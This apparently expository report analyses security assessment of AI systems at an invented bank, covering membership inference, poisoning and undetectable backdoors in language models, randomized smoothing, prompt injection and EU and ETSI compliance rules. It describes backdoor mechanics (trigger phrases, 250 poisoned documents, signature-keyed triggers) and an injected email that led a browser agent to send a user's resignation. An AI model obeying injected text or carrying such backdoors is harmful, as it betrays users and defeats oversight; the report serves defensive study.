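An attack can score only 51% and still recognise 40 former borrowers with certainty, if it guesses at everyone else. Those 40 people have lost their privacy entirely. The assessor should therefore ask how many people the attack identifies with high confidence, as well as for the average. The result also depends on which attack the assessor uses. Nasr and colleagues list defences against this kind of inference among those that later, better attacks have repeatedly broken.

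### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Poisoning is harder to test for because the attack is finished before the assessment begins. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs a roughly constant number of poisoned documents, regardless of the size of the training set. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an enormous number of documents. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

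Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

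At that level, reading a sample of the data is very unlikely to reveal the poisoning. If ordinary documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set would contain about 155 million documents. An inspector who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. Automated searches can cover the whole dataset, but the people designing them need some idea of what to look for.

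Testing the finished model isn't much easier. In a related experiment, a trigger phrase made a model switch from English to German, but similar-looking phrases mostly did not. An assessor who doesn't know the trigger would have to guess it almost exactly.

The study has limits that matter for the bank. A backdoor that makes an agent approve certain payslips might need more poisoned examples than one that produces gibberish, which is a simpler behaviour. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors planted this early survive the later training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant. But when they poisoned fine-tuning data, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share. That case is closer to the bank's, because the bank fine-tunes its model on documents that customers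 supply.

### Backdoors that no test can find

A dishonest trainer has more power than someone who secretly adds documents to the training data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier and tests the result thoroughly. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it.

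"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first describes a backdoor that can be added to any classifier using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a hidden check that changes the model's answer when the input carries a valid signature. An assessor who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can do that, so more queries don't help.

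An assessor with full access to the model might find the added check. The second construction prevents such detection for certain simple types of model. The trainer runs the normal algorithm on the proper data and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm uses at the start. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as assumed, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with access to the weights and all the training data.

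Suppose a training method always produced models with no adversarial examples. If a dishonest trainer could backdoor it undetectably, the trainer could produce a second model in which every input had an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish the two. A certificate based only on examining the finished model could therefore not rule out the backdoored one.

The proof for assessors with full access covers only two simple kinds of model, not today's large language models, and it requires the trainer to be the attacker. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned examples cannot achieve the same secrecy. The argument is that if the model can learn the trigger rule from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with the weights and the same number of examples can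 learn it too. Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which usually come from red-teaming or from investigating an actual attack. Kaneko's result is therefore more useful to a bank that has already had an incident than to an assessor deciding whether to approve a new model.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risk without detecting the backdoor. A trainer could prove that it ran the agreed algorithm with random numbers it did not choose, although this takes considerably more computation than ordinary training. The bank has no such proof for a downloaded model, so it has to rely partly on evidence about the supplier, such as who had access to the training process. Tests of the model cannot replace this evidence.

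### A guarantee with a radius

They also suggest adding random noise to each input before the model processes it. This is the idea behind randomized smoothing, one of the few methods that give a mathematical guarantee against evasion for large models. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the standard version of this guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

Start with any classifier *f* and an input *x*. Make many copies of *x*, add different random noise to each, and ask *f* to classify them all. The smoothed classifier *g* gives whichever answer comes up most often. An attacker's small change tends to disappear among the much larger random ones. The guarantee is that *g* gives the same answer for every altered input *x* + *δ* as long as the size of the change, ‖*δ*‖₂, is less than

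R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

- R is the radius within which the answer cannot change, in the same units as the input.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, which the designer chooses.
- pA is the probability that *f* gives the most common answer to a noisy copy, or a lower bound on that probability.
- pB is the probability of the next most common answer, or an upper bound on it.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99% of a standard normal distribution lies below 2.33.

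With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. If the bank's scoring model measured income in units of €10,000, changing only the stated income by less than about €11,600 could not alter the decision on that application. If an applicant changed several numbers, the limit would apply to the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The theorem assumes nothing about *f*, so within the radius the guarantee holds even if a dishonest trainer has put a backdoor in *f*. Nobody who knows only pA and pB can guarantee a larger radius. The exact probabilities are unknown in practice, so the method estimates them by sampling. For each photograph in their main experiment, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds, and accepted a 0.1% chance of a wrong guarantee. The classifier was both correct and provably stable within a radius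 of 0.5 for 49% of the test images, and within a radius of 3 for only 12%. A change of size 1 is enough to alter ten pixels by 80 brightness levels each, out of 255.

The guarantee applies to only one input at a time, and only to the smoothed classifier. It shows that the answer is stable, but a badly trained model can be stable and wrong. Stability is also a drawback for the bank, because an honest applicant who really earns €11,000 less gets the same decision. Many entries on a loan form, such as job title, are categories, and adding a little noise to a category makes no sense. An attacker can also look for inputs on which the votes are nearly tied, so that the system gives no answer.

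Most importantly, the theorem covers only small numerical changes, so it does not apply to prompt injection, which is perhaps the bank's most serious problem. A hidden instruction in a payslip adds new words, and no useful measure of distance makes all harmful additions small and all legitimate ones large.

### Can prompt injection be fixed, or only contained?

David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues for containment. He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In conventional security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged user tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can correct an ordinary one, but he thinks a language model will always be open to such tricks. He warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection, and against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless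 ways. Attacks on databases through web forms led to about a decade of breaches before safer designs became normal, and he fears prompt injection will do the same.

OpenAI puts more weight on improving the model. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find weaknesses in its browser agent. The attacker can try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and revise the text before using it. In one case, it planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of the out-of-office reply the user had requested. OpenAI trains the agent against what the attacker finds and repeats the process.

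*GPT-Red* (2026) describes the company's later system, which applies the same idea on a much larger scale, with an attacker and defenders training against each other. OpenAI reports that the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a sixth as many failures on the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection. According to The Hacker News (2026), the comparison is with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model four months earlier. A ratio from a company's own test doesn't show how many failures remain, and the attacker was trained less on images and on attacks spread over several turns.

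The disagreement is narrow, because OpenAI also considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and uses safeguards outside the model as well. The dispute is over whether training can make failures rare enough that an agent may safely hold broad privileges. The Google DeepMind results support part of each position. Training and greater capability seem to help a good deal, since Gemini 4 Argon resisted the strongest attacker in 66 scenarios and Gemini 3.6 Flash in only one. But Argon is also the strongest attacker, and its attacks on itself still succeeded in a third of the scenarios. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should probably not rely on hardening the model alone. For a bank, the case for containment is stronger than the case for relying on training, because one successful attack could expose customers' records.

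Containment means that ordinary software, which follows fixed rules, decides what the model may do. David C cites work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major designs of this kind. A common principle is to prevent untrusted text from influencing what happens next. The bank could split its assistant into two parts. A model with no access to tools would read the payslip and return only a few numbers in fixed fields. Separate software would check their format, look up only the applicant's own record, and send email only to the address on file. It would also log refused requests, because an attacker usually needs several attempts and the early failures can warn the bank.

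This also makes the assessor's work easier, because there is no need to estimate how often an attack on the model succeeds. The assessor can assume that it always does, replace the model's output with whatever an attacker would want, and check what the surrounding software allows. If the software cannot send one customer's records to another, the success rate of the injection does not matter for that threat.

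The design makes the assistant less flexible, since it could no longer write to an employer to clear up a discrepancy. It also cannot protect the numbers, because a hidden instruction could still make the reading model return double the real income in a valid field. The bank would need to compare the figure with another source, such as the salary payments on the applicant's bank statement.

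## The European Union: a legal duty, a draft standard and mostly self-assessment

Under the EU's AI Act, the invented bank would choose most of the security tests for its own scoring model and judge the results itself. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. These systems include stand-alone systems for sensitive uses such as employment, education, law enforcement and credit assessment, and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be secure, and Article 55 sets separate duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

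### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15*, an online copy of the official text, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The paragraph on cybersecurity has three parts:

1. The system must be resilient when unauthorised third parties try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.
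2. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks.
3. The solutions for AI-specific vulnerabilities must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

The word "appropriate" means that the required level of security depends on the system. A model that scores 20,000 loan applications a year presumably needs stronger protection than one that a small credit union uses fifty times a year. But Article 15 contains no figures, such as a maximum success rate for attacks, so the bank cannot tell from the Act whether a 1% success rate, which the test with 300 payslips could not rule out, is low enough.

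"Where appropriate" allows a provider to leave out measures that make no sense for its system. The bank trained its scoring model from scratch on its own loans, so the model has no pre-trained component to poison and doesn't need measures against model poisoning. That reasoning would hardly apply to the bank's assistant, which runs on a downloaded language model. The phrase does not qualify the first part of the duty. If the bank took no measures against evasion and a broker then manipulated the scoring model, the bank would have to explain why it had considered such measures inappropriate.

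The wording has some gaps. Copying the weights or working out who once borrowed from the bank does not alter the system's use, outputs or performance, so these attacks seem to fall outside the first part, although the third part names confidentiality attacks. An employee who swaps the model file may not be a "third party". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which compares the legal terms with machine-learning research, also finds shortcomings in these provisions. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but does not mention benchmarks for cybersecurity, which makes measurement another difficulty.

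### Later dates, and an exemption for existing systems

The bank does not have to comply yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), came into force six days earlier. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those that form part of regulated products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses with the December 2027 date. The legislators said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were late.

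A high-risk system put into service before the relevant date is exempt from the requirements unless its design later changes significantly. If one copy of a product was on the market before that date, later copies of the same type and model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The bank could therefore start using a scoring model in November 2027 and keep it for years without meeting Article 15. The amendment leaves unclear whether yearly retraining on new loans counts as a significant change in design. The exemption may also discourage the bank from redesigning the model to resist attacks as they improve, because the old model stays exempt and a redesign could bring the bank under the full requirements.

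The amendment also moves AI in machinery almost entirely under the EU's machinery law, to which the Commission must add matching requirements by August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit particular AI Act requirements, including those of Article 15, where the law covering the product gives at least equivalent protection.

### The draft standard, prEN 18282

EU product laws usually state a general duty and leave the technical detail to European standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. The intended standard for the security part of Article 15 is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), better known as prEN 18282.

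The standard is still a draft. Its public enquiry, in which standards bodies and others can comment, opened on 7 May 2026. A catalogue entry from that summer gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date and lists the document as not harmonised. On that schedule, nobody can rely on it for a presumption of conformity in December 2026. The ETSI standard, EN 304 223, covers similar attacks but does not create this presumption either.

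The draft has the provider work through a fixed sequence. For the scoring model, it might look like this:

1. Circumstances. The bank describes where and how it uses the model and lists the assets to protect, such as the weights and the old loan files. Anyone can submit an application, so anyone can query the model.
2. Vulnerabilities. The model learns every year from loans that an attacker could have taken out on purpose.
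3. Threats. A fraud ring could exploit this weakness, and a dishonest broker could vary an application until it passes.
4. Risks. The bank estimates the probability and size of each loss, then decides which risks matter and which it will accept.
5. Measures. The bank chooses protections against each class of attack.
6. Tests. The bank checks whether the protections work.
7. Documentation. The bank records all of this, along with instructions for the system's users.

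The draft groups its measures under 25 headings, one for each pairing of the five attack classes and five verbs in Article 15. The next table illustrates what ten of these headings could mean for the bank. The draft does not prescribe the examples.

| | Data poisoning by the fraud ring | Evasion by the broker |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Cap the number of loans from one shop in the training data | Limit how often anyone can resubmit an application |
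| Detect | Look for borrowers who share a shop and repay unusually well | Flag near-identical applications with different job titles |
| Respond | Go back to last year's model | Suspend automatic decisions on that broker's applications |
| Resolve | Remove the ring's loans and retrain | Stop using facts that applicants can easily misstate |
| Control | Keep first loans small for groups that the new model suddenly favours | Have a loan officer review narrow approvals |

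In the draft, "control" means limiting the consequences of an attack over time, as distinct from preventing or detecting it. The term has a broader meaning elsewhere in security.

The draft fills two gaps in the Act's list of threats. Article 15 does not name prompt injection, but CEN-CENELEC define both its direct and indirect forms. They also extend the term data poisoning to cover documents that a system retrieves while running. The separate subclause on threats to generative AI takes up only about a page, compared with about eleven for the five older attack classes. For the bank's assistant, prompt injection probably matters more than most of what those eleven pages cover.

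The draft excludes conventional cybersecurity, such as the protection of passwords, servers and networks. Its definition of model theft does include copying the model through direct access, so it covers an intruder who uses a stolen password to take the weights file. According to Recital 76 in the Act's explanatory preamble, providers should also take account of the underlying computer infrastructure as appropriate. A bank that followed only prEN 18282 would therefore still need other standards for its ordinary computers.

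The presumption of conformity has the same limit. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an analysis by the law firm CMS of a companion draft on quality management, explains that a provider gets the presumption only for the legal requirements that the standard covers. An annex to each standard lists those requirements.

### Alternatives, tests and pass marks

Because some protections do not exist for every kind of system, the draft lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies them in its technical documentation. For example, randomized smoothing does not work for job titles, so the bank could limit resubmissions instead and explain why. This exception is reasonable, but it also lets a provider call a technique unattainable when it is merely expensive.

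When the Act was still a proposal, the European Commission's research centre (JRC, 2023) concluded that a system with a weak model could still comply if measures outside the model reduced the risks effectively. It added that compliance might not be feasible for some high-risk systems using emerging AI technologies. If ordinary software prevents the bank's assistant from sending one customer's records to another, the assistant's weakness to hidden instructions matters much less. But if the bank insists on giving the assistant free access to records and email, perhaps no available measure makes it secure enough, and the legal duty would then be a reason not to use it.

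The clause on testing covers red-teaming and resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and exploitation of flaws in the model. It also addresses when to test during a system's life and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Those assumptions matter because Kurakin and colleagues showed that a model can pass against one attacker and fail badly against a stronger one.

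The clause ends with acceptance criteria, which determine whether a test result is good enough. According to its scope statement, the draft provides "objective criteria" for such decisions. But the acceptance criteria fill less than a page, and the standard has to cover systems as different as a credit-scoring model and a medical scanner. It seems very unlikely that such short criteria could set a numerical pass mark for each, so providers will probably have to choose most of the numbers.

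### Who checks

The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the Act's rules on who assesses a system. The 2026 amendment replaced parts of that article. A notified body is an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products under EU law.

| System | Who assesses it | If there is no harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|
| Most stand-alone systems, including credit scoring | The provider | The provider still assesses it |
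| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers, if it has fully applied harmonised standards | A notified body must assess it |
| Systems in regulated products | Whoever the product's own law requires | The manufacturer may lose the option of assessing it without a notified body |

If a standard is missing, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications", which have a similar effect in the table. Unless it does, the delay to prEN 18282 means that a provider of face recognition has to find a notified body, while a bank lacks guidance but still needs no outside examiner.

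The amendment clarifies that an AI component does not in itself make a third-party assessment necessary for a regulated product. If the law covering the product lets the manufacturer avoid such an assessment by applying harmonised standards, the manufacturer keeps that option, provided it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements. Notified bodies that already assess such products can also assess the AI in them if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

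A new list of codes specifies which technologies each notified body may assess. It has separate codes for systems that process structured data, text or images, for generative AI, and for emerging technologies, including agents. The codes account for the different skills needed to, say, test a medical device and attack a language model. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice of procedure affects the requirements on assessors and identifies regulatory blind spots.

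The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes how a notified body assesses a system under the AI Act's own procedure. The body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and it can get full access to the training and test data where necessary. It can demand further tests and must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can also examine the model, including its parameters, but only after all other reasonable means have failed. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate and then carries out periodic audits.

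This is a much stronger check than self-assessment, but it is still mostly a review of documents and data, so it would not reliably uncover a hidden backdoor. But an expert reader could notice that the provider had tested only old attacks, or had assumed that an attacker would give up after one attempt.

### The scoring model goes through the procedure

The bank developed its scoring model and uses it under its own name, so the Act treats the bank as the provider. Credit scoring falls under the procedure for most stand-alone systems. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* sets out that procedure in three steps.

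First, the bank verifies that its quality management system, its written rules for designing, testing and monitoring AI systems, meets Article 17 of the Act. The draft standard that CMS analysed, prEN 18286, is meant to supply the detail for this step.

Second, the bank examines its technical documentation to judge whether the model meets the Act's requirements, including Article 15. Suppose it decides that a broker should be able to turn no more than 2% of rejected applications into approvals without changing the applicant's real circumstances. Testers take 500 rejected applications and try ten misleading variants of each. The model approves a variant of four of the 500 applications, or 0.8%, so it passes.

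With 50 variants of each application, however, 45 (9%) might get through, and the same model would fail. The right number of variants depends on how many attempts a real broker gets. If the bank's software blocks an applicant after ten attempts, ten is a fair number, at least until the broker learns to spread the attempts over several accounts. If there is no such limit, the passing result means very little. The documentation should state the assumed number of attempts and explain what enforces it.

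Third, the bank checks that its development process and its monitoring of the system in use match the documentation. For example, if the documentation describes a yearly search for suspicious groups of borrowers in the training data, the bank checks that its staff carry out that search.

The bank then signs a declaration of conformity. No outside body has tested the model or issued a certificate. The bank must repeat the procedure if it substantially modifies the system, and it must also report serious incidents.

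The bank also has to decide whether the assistant belongs to the same high-risk system. The figures the assistant reads from payslips go straight into the scoring model, so a hidden instruction could change a loan decision. Assessing the assistant and the model together would be safer. The Act exempts some systems with listed uses if they pose no significant risk, but a provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasons, and authorities can ask to see them.

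The assistant also depends on an outside developer's language model. Under the amended Article 25, a provider and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. On a literal reading, the bank therefore needs a written agreement even with the developer of a free language model it downloaded. Such an agreement could give the bank evidence about how the developer guarded against poisoning, but a developer who offers a model for anyone to download may have little interest in signing agreements with thousands of users.

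### Two other ways to satisfy Article 15

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law from 2024, sets security requirements for products with digital elements, which include most software and connected devices on the EU market. If a high-risk AI system is also such a product, its maker can satisfy the security part of Article 15 of the AI Act by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act. This rule comes from Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, and the 2026 amendment repeated it in the AI Act to make it more visible. The new paragraph appears in the European Commission's *Article 42*. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* (2026) records that it has applied since 2 August 2026. The Article 15 duty starts to apply sixteen months after that date.

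The exemption for anyone who meets the Cyber Resilience Act depends on the conditions in Article 12, although the paragraph looks unconditional when read alone. The European Union explains in the amendment's preamble that a system benefits only to the extent that the maker's declaration of conformity covers the requirements of Article 15. A software company whose declaration covered only passwords, encryption and updates would still have to show what it had done about data poisoning.

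The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't make the required level of security much clearer. Its first requirement is also for "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", according to *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*, an unofficial guide from cyberresilienceact.eu. Compliance through the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover accuracy and robustness, which remain subject to the AI Act's own requirements, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 77* confirms.

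The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't usually bring in an outside assessor either. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 78*, a law firm's copy of the preamble, states that the AI Act's assessment procedure should normally also cover the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, with an exception to protect the level of assurance for critical products. A company that sells ordinary credit-scoring software could therefore still assess itself under both laws. The bank probably can't use this route for a model it built for itself and never put on the market.

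The EU can also set up certification schemes for digital products and services under its 2019 Cybersecurity Act. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a system certified under such a scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, in so far as the certificate covers them, if the Official Journal has published a reference to the scheme. A "statement of conformity" has the same effect, and a maker can issue one itself where a scheme allows this for lower-risk products.

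No certificate specifically for AI seems to be available. The first EU scheme, EUCC, certifies digital products against the Common Criteria, which long predate today's AI systems. In principle, a company could ask an EUCC laboratory to examine a product that contains AI, but a certificate for the software's access controls and encryption would create no presumption about evasion or poisoning.

The law behind these schemes may soon change. Jones Day's *EU Commission Proposes Revised Cybersecurity Act To Bolster EU Cyber Resilience* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act on 20 January 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the revision. The AI Act's text of 27 July 2026 still referred to the 2019 Cybersecurity Act.

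### How much does self-assessment prove?

A company that writes its own threat model, chooses which attackers to consider, sets the pass mark and grades the test can pass without learning much about its security. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had done well in their original evaluations. A bank could trust a similarly weak test in good faith and sign a declaration of conformity based on it.

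Open-ended requirements make this worse, because each choice they leave to the provider can lower the standard a little. The bank might decide that the fraud ring is too unlikely to matter, assume that brokers make only ten attempts, and replace an expensive technique with a cheaper one. Each decision could be defensible, but together they might leave the model weak even though its documentation is flawless.

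The danger also depends on who bears the loss. A bank has a good reason to test properly for evasion, because it loses money if a broker gets bad loans approved. But if a stranger works out who once borrowed from the bank, the customers bear most of the harm. The bank's own assessment is therefore more trustworthy for evasion than for confidentiality attacks, where the case for an outside check is strongest.

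On the other hand, precise requirements can quickly become outdated. If a standard had made the saved attacks from Dziemian and colleagues' competition its official test, some newer models would now pass it and still fail against adaptive attackers. An open-ended duty at least requires providers to consider new attacks, and an authority can ask those that don't to explain why.

There may also be too few competent assessors. If every credit-scoring, employment and education system needed a notified body's review, many providers might wait months to be assessed by people who understood the system less well than its developers did. An outside assessor would have to find out, for example, that the bank's assistant can send email, which the bank's engineers already know.

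Self-assessment also leaves a written record. The technical documentation must contain the information authorities need to judge whether a system complies, and they can fine providers that break the rules. The bank has to record in advance a list of threats, a set of measures and a test result. If an attack later succeeds, investigators can compare it with the bank's assumptions. This could deter careless work even though nobody outside the bank reads the file beforehand.

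Self-assessment is defensible as a starting point, but a declaration of conformity is weak evidence that a system resists attack. The case for self-assessment depends heavily on authorities that inspect files and employ people who can run attacks, and that do both before a disaster forces them to. This oversight is the least certain part of the arrangement, because member states were late in setting up the authorities, which is partly why the EU postponed its deadlines.

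Under Article 43, the Commission can extend the notified-body procedure, or parts of it, to credit scoring and the other stand-alone systems without a new law. It must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The most useful evidence would be how often self-assessed systems fail when someone other than the provider attacks them. Hardly anyone can collect that evidence before December 2027, when the first providers have to comply.

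## The United Kingdom's code, the ETSI standard and voluntary certificates

In December 2025, ETSI published EN 304 223, a European standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The invented bank can download it free of charge while it waits for prEN 18282, on the same subject, to be finished. No law obliges the bank to follow EN 304 223. The standard is based on British government advice, and most of its wording still comes from a voluntary British code.

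### From guidelines to a European Standard

In November 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its American counterpart, CISA, released guidelines for developing AI systems securely. According to NCSC New Zealand's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), 23 agencies endorsed them. The guidelines cover AI systems from design into use. For systems in use, they recommend logging, monitoring, managing updates and sharing information, according to the copy hosted by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre.

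Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then wrote numbered requirements based on this advice. It published a draft for comment in May 2024 and the final version, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), the following January.

In response to comments, DSIT turned a recommendation to publish digital fingerprints of model components into a requirement, according to its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). But it cut back the detailed provisions on testing, because some respondents found them too prescriptive and there was no internationally agreed framework for red-teaming. That left the code vaguest about testing, where an assessor most needs detail. Only 45% of respondents thought the draft detailed enough, and DSIT put further explanation into a separate guide.

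ETSI adopted the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and upgraded it to a European Standard in December. The upgrade changed the document's status more than its content. National standards bodies from over 30 countries could comment on it, and they had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting one. On the code's web page, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the government promises to update the British text to match ETSI's. The page still listed no update in May 2026.

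### Thirteen principles and three main roles

ETSI arranges 13 principles in five phases of a system's life. The examples in the last column are illustrations, not part of the standard.

| Phase | Principles | What this could mean for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats<br>2. Design for security as well as performance<br>3. Evaluate threats and manage risks<br>4. Enable human responsibility | Decide whether the assistant needs to send email at all |
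| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets<br>6. Secure the infrastructure<br>7. Secure the supply chain<br>8. Document data, models and prompts<br>9. Test and evaluate | Record every change to the assistant's hidden instructions |
| Secure deployment | 10. Inform and support users | Tell loan officers how the assistant can fail |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Supply updates and fixes<br>12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Look into a sudden rise in approved loans |
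| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Delete a retired scoring model and the loan files it no longer needs |

Most of the duties fall on three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators build it into their own infrastructure and maintain it. Data custodians control who may use the data and protect its integrity. One organisation can hold several roles. The bank holds all three because it trained and runs the scoring model and controls the old loan files. It is also a developer of the language model it downloaded, because it fine-tuned that model and fine-tuning counts as adapting.

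The division of duties matters more when the developer and the system operator are different companies. If a developer cannot resolve a threat, it must tell the system operators, who must tell the users. Prompt injection has no complete remedy, so this duty should apply to practically every supplier of a language model. The bank would then learn of the problem from its supplier and have to explain it to its loan officers.

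The British code has a gap in the supply chain. DSIT says companies that offer or sell models but do not develop or deploy them are unlikely to be in the code's scope, and refers them to its codes on software and governance. A website from which the bank downloads a free model could fall into this group, even though an attacker might replace the model file there.

### "Shall" and "should"

In the code and the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Both documents are voluntary, so their requirements bind only organisations that claim to follow them. DSIT expects those organisations to meet every requirement.

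The ETSI standard divides its principles into 72 provisions, of which 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only recommendations. The recommendations are concentrated in a few areas, where they make up four of the five provisions on human responsibility, four of the six on testing and three of the four on monitoring.

| Subject | Required ("shall") | Only recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
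| Threats | Analyse threats and manage the risks | Cover attacks specific to AI; review the threat model regularly |
| Public training data | Record how the developer obtained it, its origin and its use | Record the web address and the time of download |
| Testing | Test before release and before deployment | Use independent testers with relevant skills |
| Logs | Record what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs for attacks and unexpected behaviour |
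| Updates | Provide security updates where possible | Test a major update as if it were a new model |

The bank could therefore meet every requirement on logs without ever reading the logs. It could also meet the testing requirement by having the team that built the assistant test it. An organisation that ignored all 23 recommendations could still truthfully claim to meet the requirements, so a customer should ask which recommendations it followed.

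DSIT wrote in its response that it had changed the provision on continuously monitoring and reviewing infrastructure from "should" to "shall". The published code still has "should", apparently by mistake, and ETSI kept that wording.

### Four provisions in practice

**Threat modelling.** Developers and system operators must analyse threats to their systems. ETSI recommends that they include attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion (working out sensitive facts about the training data from a model's outputs). This list omits prompt injection, although ETSI mentions the indirect form in its introduction. A bank that used the three examples as a checklist would miss the payslip with hidden instructions.

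The analysis must also address any risk that arises when someone introduces or changes a setting. Suppose the assistant could at first only write summaries, and the bank later lets it send email. The model is the same, but a successful injection can now leak customer records, so the bank has to repeat the analysis.

ETSI also requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risks of those permissions. The Bank of Russia's 21 controls include no such limit on the model itself. For the invented bank, ETSI's limit on permissions is probably the most valuable requirement in the standard, because it reduces the damage a successful injection can do.

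Developers must publish hashes for the model components they share. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. The bank can therefore use the developer's hash to check whether its downloaded language model has been altered.

This check catches a file that someone altered after the developer calculated the hash. It does not reveal a backdoor that was already there, because the developer calculated the hash from the poisoned model and the two will match. An attacker who controls the download page can also replace both the file and the published hash, so the bank should get the hash through a separate channel. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the bank then needs to calculate its own hash, which would also reveal if an employee later swapped the file.

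**Records of training data.** Developers must document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it. ETSI's reason is that people usually discover poisoning after training, if at all. Souly and colleagues' experiments support this, since they show that a small number of poisoned documents can create a backdoor.

A record is more useful once somebody has reported an attack. Suppose an attacker bought a lapsed web domain on 3 March and put poisoned text on it. A developer who downloaded a page from that domain in February has the old text, while one who downloaded it in April may have the poisoned version. Without the download date, neither can tell which version they have. But recording the date and web address is only recommended, as is sharing the documentation with operators, so the bank may have to rely on its supplier to say whether the attack affected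 its model.

The provision also covers only public data. The fraud ring's loans are in the bank's private files, which fall under a broader requirement to keep an audit trail for datasets. That audit trail, too, helps with the investigation but does not detect the fraud.

**New tests after a major update.** ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again, but it does not define "major". A larger language model would surely qualify. The yearly retraining of the scoring model is less clear, because it adds only one year of loans and leaves the code unchanged. However, the fraud ring gets its data into the model through those new loans.

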